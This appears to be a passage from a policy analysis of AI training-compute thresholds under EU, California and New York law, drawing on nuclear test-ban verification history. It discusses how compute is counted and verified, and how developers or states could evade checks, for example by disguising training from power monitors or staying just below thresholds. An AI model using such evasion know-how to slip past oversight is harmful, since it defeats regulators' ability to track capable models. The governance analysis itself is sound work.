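New York at first took the opposite approach. Its RAISE Act of December 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, which describes distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar capabilities". Officials would not have needed to count the operations used to train the smaller model, but they might have had to argue about how similar the two models were. Cooley reports that an amendment in March 2026 removed this provision, along with a condition that the model's compute had cost more than $100 million.

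Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging their parameters. Under the EU guidelines, the merged model's total includes the compute used for each original model. Merging two models that took 6 × 10^24 operations each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, although the merging itself takes almost no computation. The total is less clear if the models come from the same base model. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, makes two variants with another 5 × 10^23 each, and averages them. Adding the variants' totals gives 1.3 × 10^25, but that counts the base model's compute twice. Counting each operation once gives 7 × 10^24. This seems the better reading, since the company trained the base model only once, but the annex doesn't cover the case.

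| Item | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned runs | exclude, unless the model inherits parameters from them | no rule |
| Reinforcement learning | include under the general rule | include by name |
| Private synthetic data | include, with discarded samples | no rule |
| Public synthetic data | exclude | no rule |
| Training of the larger model in distillation | exclude | no rule |
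| Merged models | include the compute behind each part | no rule |
| Recalculated results | exclude | no rule |

### Changing another company's model

The company that fine-tunes a model is often not the one that trained it. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 6 × 10^24 operations.

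A new provider that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

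The Commission chose a fraction of the original model's training compute because putting the same new data through a larger model takes more operations. California's vetoed SB 1047 had used a fixed figure. According to the California State Assembly, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created another covered model. That figure is 30% of 10^26 operations but 3% of 10^27, so proportionally smaller changes would have been enough as models grew.

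If a company modifying a model doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original took, its limit under the guidelines is a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. This can be much lower than the limit for a company that knows the figure. For example, if a model without systemic risk took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, a company that knew this could use up to 3 × 10^24 to modify it without becoming a provider. A company that couldn't know or estimate the figure could use only about a ninetieth of that.

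The one-third rule also leaves a gap. Suppose a laboratory releases that same model of 9 × 10^24 operations, and an unconnected start-up trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the start-up has used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't a provider by this test, and the laboratory is responsible only for development that it does itself or has others do on its behalf. Apparently neither has to notify the Commission. Officials who learned of the model could still argue that the change was significant, since the fraction is only indicative.

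None of the three American laws appears to have a one-third rule. In California, responsibility depends on two poorly matched definitions. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and uses another 10^24 operations to do so. The result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But the California Legislature defined a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and the start-up has used a hundredth of the required amount. On that reading, the start-up has none of a frontier developer's duties for its version.

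Cooley is more cautious about New York's matching law and advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether it covers them. The advice is sensible, but the narrower reading seems stronger, because the reference to the person's own computing power would have little purpose if a small modification were enough to bring a company under the law.

### The 30% margin

Providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. The European Commission expects the figure to be accurate, in the provider's "best judgement", to within 30% of the reported value. When notifying the Commission, the provider must report the total to two significant figures, describe its method and document its assumptions. With a 30% margin, however, 8.1 × 10^25 is hard to distinguish from 8.0 × 10^25.

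Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^25 operations. The true total may then be anywhere between 5.6 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26. That whole range is above the European threshold, but only part of it is above California's threshold of 10^26, and California's definition allows no margin. The developer could therefore file an acceptable estimate in Europe without knowing whether the model is a frontier model in California. If every value in the range were equally likely, the chance that the model had exceeded California's threshold would be about 8%. A court with no better evidence would probably decide for the developer.

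The same doubt arises at the EU's own threshold for any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported, the largest models would pass through that range in just over five months. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must therefore keep monitoring its compute use during training and for as long as the model remains in use.

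The margin makes most sense before training, when nobody knows how well the chips will perform or whether the developer will extend the run. Afterwards the developer has logs of the tokens and chip time, which should remove most of this uncertainty. People can still disagree about what to include, however good the logs are. In the examples above, counting the attempts the model wrote during reinforcement learning raised the total by about a fifth, and counting recalculated results raised it by a third. Developers shouldn't use an allowance for measurement error to cover choices about what to count.

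### What a counting convention can settle

Regulators can settle several of these disputes by choosing a rule, even a slightly arbitrary one. They can decide that only active parameters count, that a token counts each time the model processes it, that precision makes no difference, and that training compute shared by merged models counts once. These rules should still work after most changes in how developers train models. The EU guidelines already contain some of them, and the Commission can revise the guidelines without new legislation.

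New York may be able to do the same. According to Cooley, the amended RAISE Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, whereas California's law gives its administering agency no similar power. Californian developers will probably have to rely on their own reading of the law until the Legislature or a court clarifies it.

It is much harder to settle in advance which activities count as training. The EU's test of whether compute contributed to capabilities and California's "material modifications" are both standards, so someone has to apply them afresh to each new method. For example, a company might train its next model on answers that its current model wrote for customers. Those answers contribute to the new model's abilities, which suggests that the operations used to generate them should count. But the recital refers to activities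 "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and the company produced the answers to serve customers. A popular model may write far more for its customers than any developer would generate for training, so counting those answers could make the total several times larger.

Continuous training would cause a different problem. Suppose a model starts with 6 × 10^24 operations and its developer adds 5 × 10^23 every month. The EU treats all of the developer's later work as part of the same model, so the total passes 10^25 in the ninth month, even though that month's update is no larger than the previous eight.

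Even the exclusion for research depends on how developers work, because it covers only lessons learnt by humans. If an AI system ran thousands of small experiments, chose the best training method and applied it, no human would have learnt the lesson, so the compute spent on the experiments might count towards the total. The Commission could extend the exclusion to lessons learnt by machines, but it would then exclude automated searches for a more capable model, which are hard to distinguish from training.

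Officials could reduce the problem by asking providers to break down each total. The guidelines require only one figure and a description of how the provider reached it. If the declaration listed compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and generated data, along with inherited compute, as separate figures, an official could recalculate the total whenever the counting convention changed. The official could also see whether a model was below the threshold because its developer used less compute or because the developer left some out of the count.

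## Checking a figure that someone else has declared

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, one of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for a compute cap, in July 1974. It limited the yield, or energy released, of an underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The dispute was about how to measure a yield in another country, and a treaty on training compute would raise a similar problem.

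The figure of 150 kilotons came from bargaining. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary insisted on it. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that he had expected something like 100, 200 or 300.

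### Measuring an explosion from another continent

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) left each side to check the other by "national technical means", mainly seismometers outside the other's territory. Stations all over the world pick up an explosion of 150 kilotons, so neither country could hide one, though they could dispute its size.

Estimating the size took two steps. Analysts first measured the P waves, which are the fastest waves to arrive from an explosion, and turned their height into a magnitude, M, on a logarithmic scale. They then worked out the yield in kilotons, q, from the formula

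M = A + B log q + bias correction

The United States had derived the constants A and B from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where it knew the yields. The rock deep beneath both places is unusually hot and weakens the waves. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. Without a correction, the formula overstates Soviet yields. The Americans already had evidence of this problem in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

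In 1977 a US Air Force review panel agreed that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet bomb. The real constants were secret, but plausible values show the effect. If B is 0.75 and the true bias is 0.35 units of magnitude, a 150-kiloton test looks like 440 kilotons with no correction and about 257 with half the correction. The panel's caution made it likely that the Soviet Union would appear to cheat whenever it tested close to the limit.

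The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, since tests that had looked like 300 kilotons then came out as compliant. The suspicion was understandable, because the change was convenient for a government that wanted a further test ban, and the United States had never measured a test of known yield at the Soviet site. But the Alaskan result was older than the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that neglecting the geology had led to overestimates and incorrect claims of cheating. According to van der Vink and Paine, the best estimate of the correction still put a few Soviet tests above 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been within the limit.

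That random error was also large. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have been 300. This was misleading about a country's chances of cheating undetected, because a country that set off 300 kilotons would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600.

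The parties had planned to correct the bias. Under the original protocol, each would give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct area of its test sites, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But they were to exchange these data on ratification, and some US senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. The parties did not exchange the data, which might have reassured the senators, until June 1988.

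### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

President Reagan wanted a different instrument, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a second hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and they calculate the yield from the speed at which the cable shortens. The administration expected this to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But for a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also requires the testing country's cooperation at a known site, so it cannot reveal a secret test.

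Seismologists thought their methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, combining them gives a result accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). Estimates from three kinds of seismic wave, each accurate to within a factor of two, would together be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods.

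The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported in December 1987 that Washington insisted on CORRTEX and Moscow on seismic measurement. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had met in Geneva that year, and the two sides decided to settle the matter by trying both methods. Each country would explode one bomb at its own site while the other's scientists measured the explosion.

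The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX, the method the Americans preferred, measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the treaty limit. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The State Department said that the test had complied, which was probably true, since both results were within the instruments' known errors. After the second explosion, in Kazakhstan on 14 September, Reagan said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

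Under the 1990 protocol, the verifying country could use the cable, seismic stations on the other country's territory, or both for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. It could also inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons, but if the planned yield was above 50, it could do so only if it did not use the cable. If a test had an unusual layout, the verifying country could demand a second, standard explosion for comparison. The treaty, which entered into force in December 1990, has five short articles, while the protocol opens with 32 definitions, covering such things as the hole for the cable and the size of a rock sample.

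Van der Vink and Paine think verification was largely a pretext, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the uncertainty because they wanted to keep testing and put off a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine opposed that policy themselves, but they have some evidence, since the US government refused to publish Soviet yield data even though Moscow had reportedly agreed to its release. If they are right, a better instrument would not have ended the quarrel much sooner. But the administrations could use this pretext only because the parties had agreed on a number without agreeing how to measure it.

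A treaty on training compute would need an agreed instrument in the same sense, including the conversion formula, the data to calibrate it and the error that both sides will tolerate. Assumed utilisation could easily cause the same problem as geology did, because one wrong figure would bias every estimate for a site. The two governments could copy the 1988 experiment by training a model of known size in each other's data centres and comparing the estimates.

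Even then they would lack one advantage the seismologists had. A large training run sends no signal through the ground for foreign stations to detect, so somebody has to find the data centre before measuring what it does.

### From public estimates to company records

The possible checks on training compute differ mainly in how much access they need. The table lists them from the least to the most.

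| Check | What it can prove | Error | Cost to secrecy | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates | that a declared total is plausible or not | a factor of 3 to 30 | none | yes |
| Notifications and documents | how the developer reached its total | small if the records are honest | the regulator learns the model's design | yes, in the EU |
| Audits | that separate records agree | small if the records are honest | an auditor sees the logs | only in part |
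| Cloud companies' records | how many chip-hours a customer rented | about a factor of 2, from utilisation | modest | records exist, reporting duties are rare |
| Chip counts and power readings | the most a site could have computed, and perhaps whether it was training | from 6% to over 100% of the site's capacity | modest | partly, in experiments |
| On-site inspection | which chips are present and whether anyone has tampered with them | depends on the sample | high | not under any AI treaty |
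| Chip logs with partial re-running | that the declared run produced the model | small in principle | low if the protections work | no |

Outsiders already estimate a model's training compute when its developer doesn't disclose it. *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, uses published totals where they exist. Otherwise, Epoch AI's staff calculate a total from the model's design and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the run. They label each record "Confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains that the labels now refer to 90% confidence intervals, so even a "Confident" record has about a one in ten chance of being off by more than a factor of 3.

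For example, Epoch AI estimated xAI's Grok 4 model at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of 3, the true total is between 1.7 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27, so the whole range is above California's threshold. If it is off by up to a factor of 10, the true total could be as low as half the threshold. An outside estimate can therefore give an official good reason to question a company that has declared a far lower figure, but it can't settle whether a model near the threshold is above it. Outside estimates also become less accurate as companies publish less.

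A regulator can go further by asking the company. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request documents from providers and, if those are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. A provider that supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An official who has the training logs can calculate the number of operations from the model's design and again from the chips, then compare the results. Suppose a company declares 8 × 10^24 operations, but its records show that 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, worked on the model for 90 days. At full speed those chips could have performed 7.8 × 10^25 operations. If the declared figure is right, they ran at about 10% of their peak, so the company would have to explain either very poor engineering or a gap in its count.

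An auditor could do the same comparison without the regulator seeing the logs, and could also check invoices and electricity bills. The closest legal equivalent is the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028, though it will mainly cover whether a developer follows its safety commitments. All these records come from the company, so a careful forger could make them agree, but would need help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes whistleblower programmes as among the forms of verification most ready for use, because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

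Cloud companies hold records that the developer did not write. A bill for chip-hours shows how much hardware a customer rented and when, but not what the customer ran on it. A customer can also divide a run among several providers, and the largest developers often train in their own data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Five include reports of compute use, but only two would have compute providers identify their customers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required providers to do this, but SB 53 does not.

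### Counting chips and reading meters

The number of chips at a site limits how much computation could have been done there. This limit works well as a check on a small company, but the largest developers own so many chips that it is too high to be useful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million H100s in late 2025. A million H100s at 35% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations in a little over three days. The number of chips in a country also doesn't show who is training large models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

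Electricity looks more promising, since every operation uses some, and an inspector can clamp a meter to a supply cable without touching the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a site could still hide. They describe its power draw as

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The inspector reads only the site's total power draw. The energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and even their values, and the overhead includes cooling and idle equipment. The operator controls all of these, so a site that does a little computation inefficiently can draw the same power as one that does much more efficiently.

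From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that the hidden work could reach at most 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. A real cheat might not reach this upper bound, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 of that capacity. Extra checks, such as re-running the declared work under the conditions inspectors had observed, reduced the upper bound to 0.059.

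For the site with 10,000 chips running for 90 days, 1.16 would allow up to 9 × 10^25 hidden operations, 0.41 up to 3.2 × 10^25, and 0.059 up to 4.6 × 10^24. Even the best result would leave room for a hidden run more than four times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, although it would rule out one above the EU's threshold. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place. A meter records everything the chips do, including the recalculated operations that the EU's guidelines let developers leave out, so a treaty that relied on meters would have to count those too.

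Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a site is doing. This matters because most large data centres have legitimate uses, and a country could declare one for inference, which means running finished models for users, then train a forbidden model there. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on.

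An inspector would more probably have a slower meter where the power enters the building. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program to find that rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight ways of hiding it. The most effective escaped detection in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed 87% of such runs. In a small experiment, the disguised training also needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

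These results are encouraging, but the readings were simulated because data centre operators keep the real ones private. Other repetitive work can produce a similar rhythm, so an alarm would justify an inspection but not an accusation. The rhythm also doesn't reveal the size of a training run, so a site that is allowed to do small runs would set off the alarm without breaking any rules. Reinforcement learning is even harder to tell apart from serving users, because a model does much the same work when it generates its attempts, even though that work may count towards its training compute.

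### Logs on the chips and re-running part of the training

The most complete proposal is still Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model of the time. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns every advanced AI chip, starting from the factory.
2. Built-in software on each chip occasionally takes a copy of the part of the model in its memory, at random times. It stores a hash of the copy, as a state would for its combat footage under the proposal for weapons records.
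3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular saved versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The developer shows which transcript each hash came from, and inspectors re-run parts of that transcript to see whether it is genuine.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a share *u* of a company's chips took part, and each of those had a chance *g* of storing a hash in the relevant period, then the probability of finding the run by inspecting *s* chips is 1 − (1 − *ug*)^*s*. For example, if chips store a hash once every ten days on average, *g* is about 95% over 30 days. If 5% of the chips took part, inspecting 48 chips then gives a 90% chance of finding the run, even if the company owns 100,000 chips.

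Shavit estimated how many inspections would give the same 90% chance of catching any run of about 10^25 operations, anywhere in the world, within a month. With ten million chips in existence, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips each, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280. A smaller run needs fewer chips, so a lower threshold requires more inspectors. By the same arithmetic, a cap of 10^24 would take about 2,300. The 90% chance applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a chip has to store a hash after the run has passed the limit.

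Repeating an entire training run would take as much computation as the original, and the result would not match exactly. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different, equally valid parameters. Even from the same starting point, small rounding differences between chips gradually add up. Short stretches of training are more predictable, so an inspector can take one saved version of the model, train it on the recorded data for a few steps and check that the result is very close to what the developer recorded.

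Re-running a small sample of these stretches can be enough. If a developer has divided a run into 10,000 stretches and falsified 1% of them, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including a false one, and re-running it takes 3% of the original compute. This check works only if a false stretch fails the test. Researchers have produced false transcripts that passed the original version of the test. Shavit leaves the design of a secure version as an open problem, and recent work has not solved it. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is hard in the optimised systems that developers use, and cryptographic proofs of training, which would avoid re-running, still require a lot of computation for large models.

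Companies would not want to show an inspector their data and models, so Shavit suggests doing the re-running on a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would load its files there, and the inspector would learn only whether they matched the hashes and passed the tests. The physical inspection is more intrusive, though a company could send its chips to a neutral site.

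None of this is in operation. The chips would need logging software that their owners can't disable, which Kimpson and colleagues note does not yet exist. Many older chips lack the security features it would require. Engineers might instead attach a separate device to each chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects such devices to confirm how much compute a run used, but points out that they would reveal nothing about data centres that don't use them.

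### A company under a regulator and a rival state

Existing checks are probably good enough to catch a gross lie by a company that mostly wants to obey the law. The regulator knows where the company is and can demand its records, fine it and hear from its employees. To conceal a run of 10^26 operations, the company would have to falsify logs and bills and keep many engineers quiet, and it would then want to sell the model to the public. The checks are much less likely to catch a 30% understatement, but most differences of that size will come from disagreements over what to count.

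A rival state can order companies to cooperate with a secret project, punish whistleblowers and keep foreign inspectors out. Baker and colleagues separate two questions that a treaty would have to answer about such a state: whether its declared computing was what it said, and whether it has undeclared computing, in known data centres or hidden ones. Chip logs and re-running declared work mostly answer the first question, and power readings help detect undeclared work at known sites, but none of these methods helps to find hidden data centres.

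Optimists reply that large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much specialised hardware and electricity. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that production could stop if inspectors were unable to do this. Hidden capacity would then be limited to chips sold before the treaty.

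Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic. They describe six layers of verification: features in the chips, devices on the network cables, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They see a plausible way round every obstacle they found, though they expect states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. To cheat undetected, a state would have to evade all six layers. If each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 5% of the time. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

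Chips already in use are a serious difficulty for the optimists. According to Epoch AI data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Much of the remainder probably has an ordinary explanation, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips may be unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips.

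Satellite images can reveal large sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The following table combines their description of sites of different sizes with the time a training run would take at each, assuming H100 chips at 35% utilisation.

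| Chips | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | rows of cooling towers beside a small building | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 11 months | 9 years | 90 years |

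The optimists' argument is therefore strong for the American threshold of 10^26. A hidden project would need a site of 10,000 chips for most of a year, or a much larger one for a shorter time, and would have a fair chance of appearing on a satellite photograph. The argument fails for MIRI's cap of 10^24, which a government could exceed within a year using one container of chips. The draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would forbid the container, but a group of 17 would also break that limit and be even harder to find.

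Those figures also hold only if nobody tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than the public evidence suggests, so the true limit could be higher or lower.

How much uncertainty a government can accept depends on how much harm a single undetected violation would do. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty for the test ban because one oversized explosion would give the Soviet Union little military advantage, and a long series of them would show up in the measurements. A regulator whose threshold triggers a reporting requirement can reason the same way. MIRI's researchers fear even one missed model, yet they set their cap at a level where a single hidden training run would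 be hardest to find.

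## Capable models below the threshold: avoidance and technical progress

A party whose product really is below the limit has nothing to hide from inspectors, whether it designed the product to stay below the limit or benefited from better technology, but the rule may still have failed to cover what its drafters intended.

### Chips made to fit an export limit

The best documented case of designing to a limit involves AI chips rather than models. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences to sell the most powerful chips to China. The requirement applied only to chips that met two thresholds. According to eeNews Europe, these were exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second and performing 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Officials multiply the speed by the number of bits, so they write the second threshold as 4,800.

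Nvidia's A100 chip reached both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and it transfers data at 600 gigabytes per second. For Chinese customers Nvidia made the A800, which seems to have been an A100 with the data transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The company said the A800 met the government's "clear test". Nvidia did the same with its faster H100, and Fortune (2023) describes the resulting H800 as tailor-made for China. A memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that these chips kept their peak processing performance.

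A slower link makes chips wait longer for each other's results during training, but engineers can arrange the work to reduce the delay. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China.

The department closed this gap a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the bureau's view that the modified chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The revision dropped the exchange rate. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its performance figure was at least 4,800, or if the figure was at least 1,600 and its performance density (the figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. CSET thinks officials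 set the lower figure of 1,600 to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, and added density to leave out older products and gaming chips.

A chip's performance density is harder to design around than its data exchange rate. A chip with a performance just under 4,800 would need an area of more than 810 square millimetres to bring its density below 5.92, and the largest chip a factory can normally print in one piece is about 860 square millimetres. Even then, the chip would fall into a middle band where some exports needed an expedited licence. That band began at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

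Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside the middle band too. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway, citing its memory speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, which the revision had dropped as a criterion.

| Chip | Performance figure | Exchange rate (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
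|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | free | licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | licence | licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | below 600 | free | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | not yet on sale | free until April 2025 |

The 2022 test was easy to avoid because it covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could reduce the feature its customers valued less. California's heavier duties likewise apply only to developers that exceed both the compute figure and the revenue figure. The EU avoided this weakness by covering a model if it either exceeds the compute figure or is designated by the Commission.

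The 2023 revision also required a licence to sell controlled chips to companies headquartered in China or to their subsidiaries anywhere, and it made chip factories investigate suspicious designs. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from cloud providers abroad. CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to have to update the rules every year.

### Whether developers have done the same with models

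*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, examines how developers might stay below a compute threshold. It calls the loopholes "potential" and names no developer that has used one. This is only weak evidence that nobody has. The paper appeared in February 2025, when the EU's duties had not begun and the American order had just been revoked, so developers had little to gain from avoiding a threshold.

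Avoidance would also be hard to detect. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, so anyone could compare the A800 with the limit. But a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations may not publish the total, and it can say that it ran out of money or data. Economists detect tax avoidance by looking for unusually many people reporting incomes just below a tax bracket. This test would work poorly on public estimates of training compute, because an outsider with an error of a factor of 3 might place that model anywhere between 3 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25 operations. A regulator that could demand the true totals would have a better chance of detecting avoidance.

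Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less of it gets a less capable model. This holds for developers far above a compute threshold, but those who planned to land just over it can get under it with almost no loss of capability. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a model's error in predicting test text is proportional to compute^(−0.15). By that formula, cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 operations to 9.9 × 10^24 raises the error by only 1.6%, less than the 2% that they treat as the smallest reliable difference. Cutting a run from 10^26 to 10^25 would raise it by about 41%.

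### Four gaps in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that improve a model by means a threshold may not count, and propose an amendment for each.

| Technique | What a rule may fail to count | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | later training that takes the total over the threshold | none given | count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
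| Reusing a model to teach another | the teacher's training | up to about 10 times | cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or divide the threshold by 10 |
| Expanding a model with new parameters | the training of the smaller model, and the saving from starting with it | 20% to 76% | lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
| Using more computation for each answer | everything after training | about 100 times | convert the extra computation into equivalent training compute |

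The gap on fine-tuning came mainly from the 2023 American order, which did not mention it. The EU already counted fine-tuning, and the newer state laws do too. The proposed minimum of 15% comes from the error formula. If 2% is the smallest reliable improvement, a developer needs 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute to achieve it. Pistillo and Villalobos rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15%. They wanted a minimum because no regulator could track all of the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

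Adopting the 15% rule today would loosen California's law in some cases. The law counts both original training and fine-tuning, so a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations of original training and another 10^25 of fine-tuning is above the state's threshold. Under the 15% rule, the fine-tuning would not count, and the model would be below the threshold.

Model reuse is harder to deal with. Besides distillation, it includes reinforcement learning methods that use an old model to speed up the training of a new one. In one experiment, the new model matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, then surpassed it. A developer could also train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model that falls below. In California, the unreleased teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, but its duty to publish information about new frontier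 models would not cover the student.

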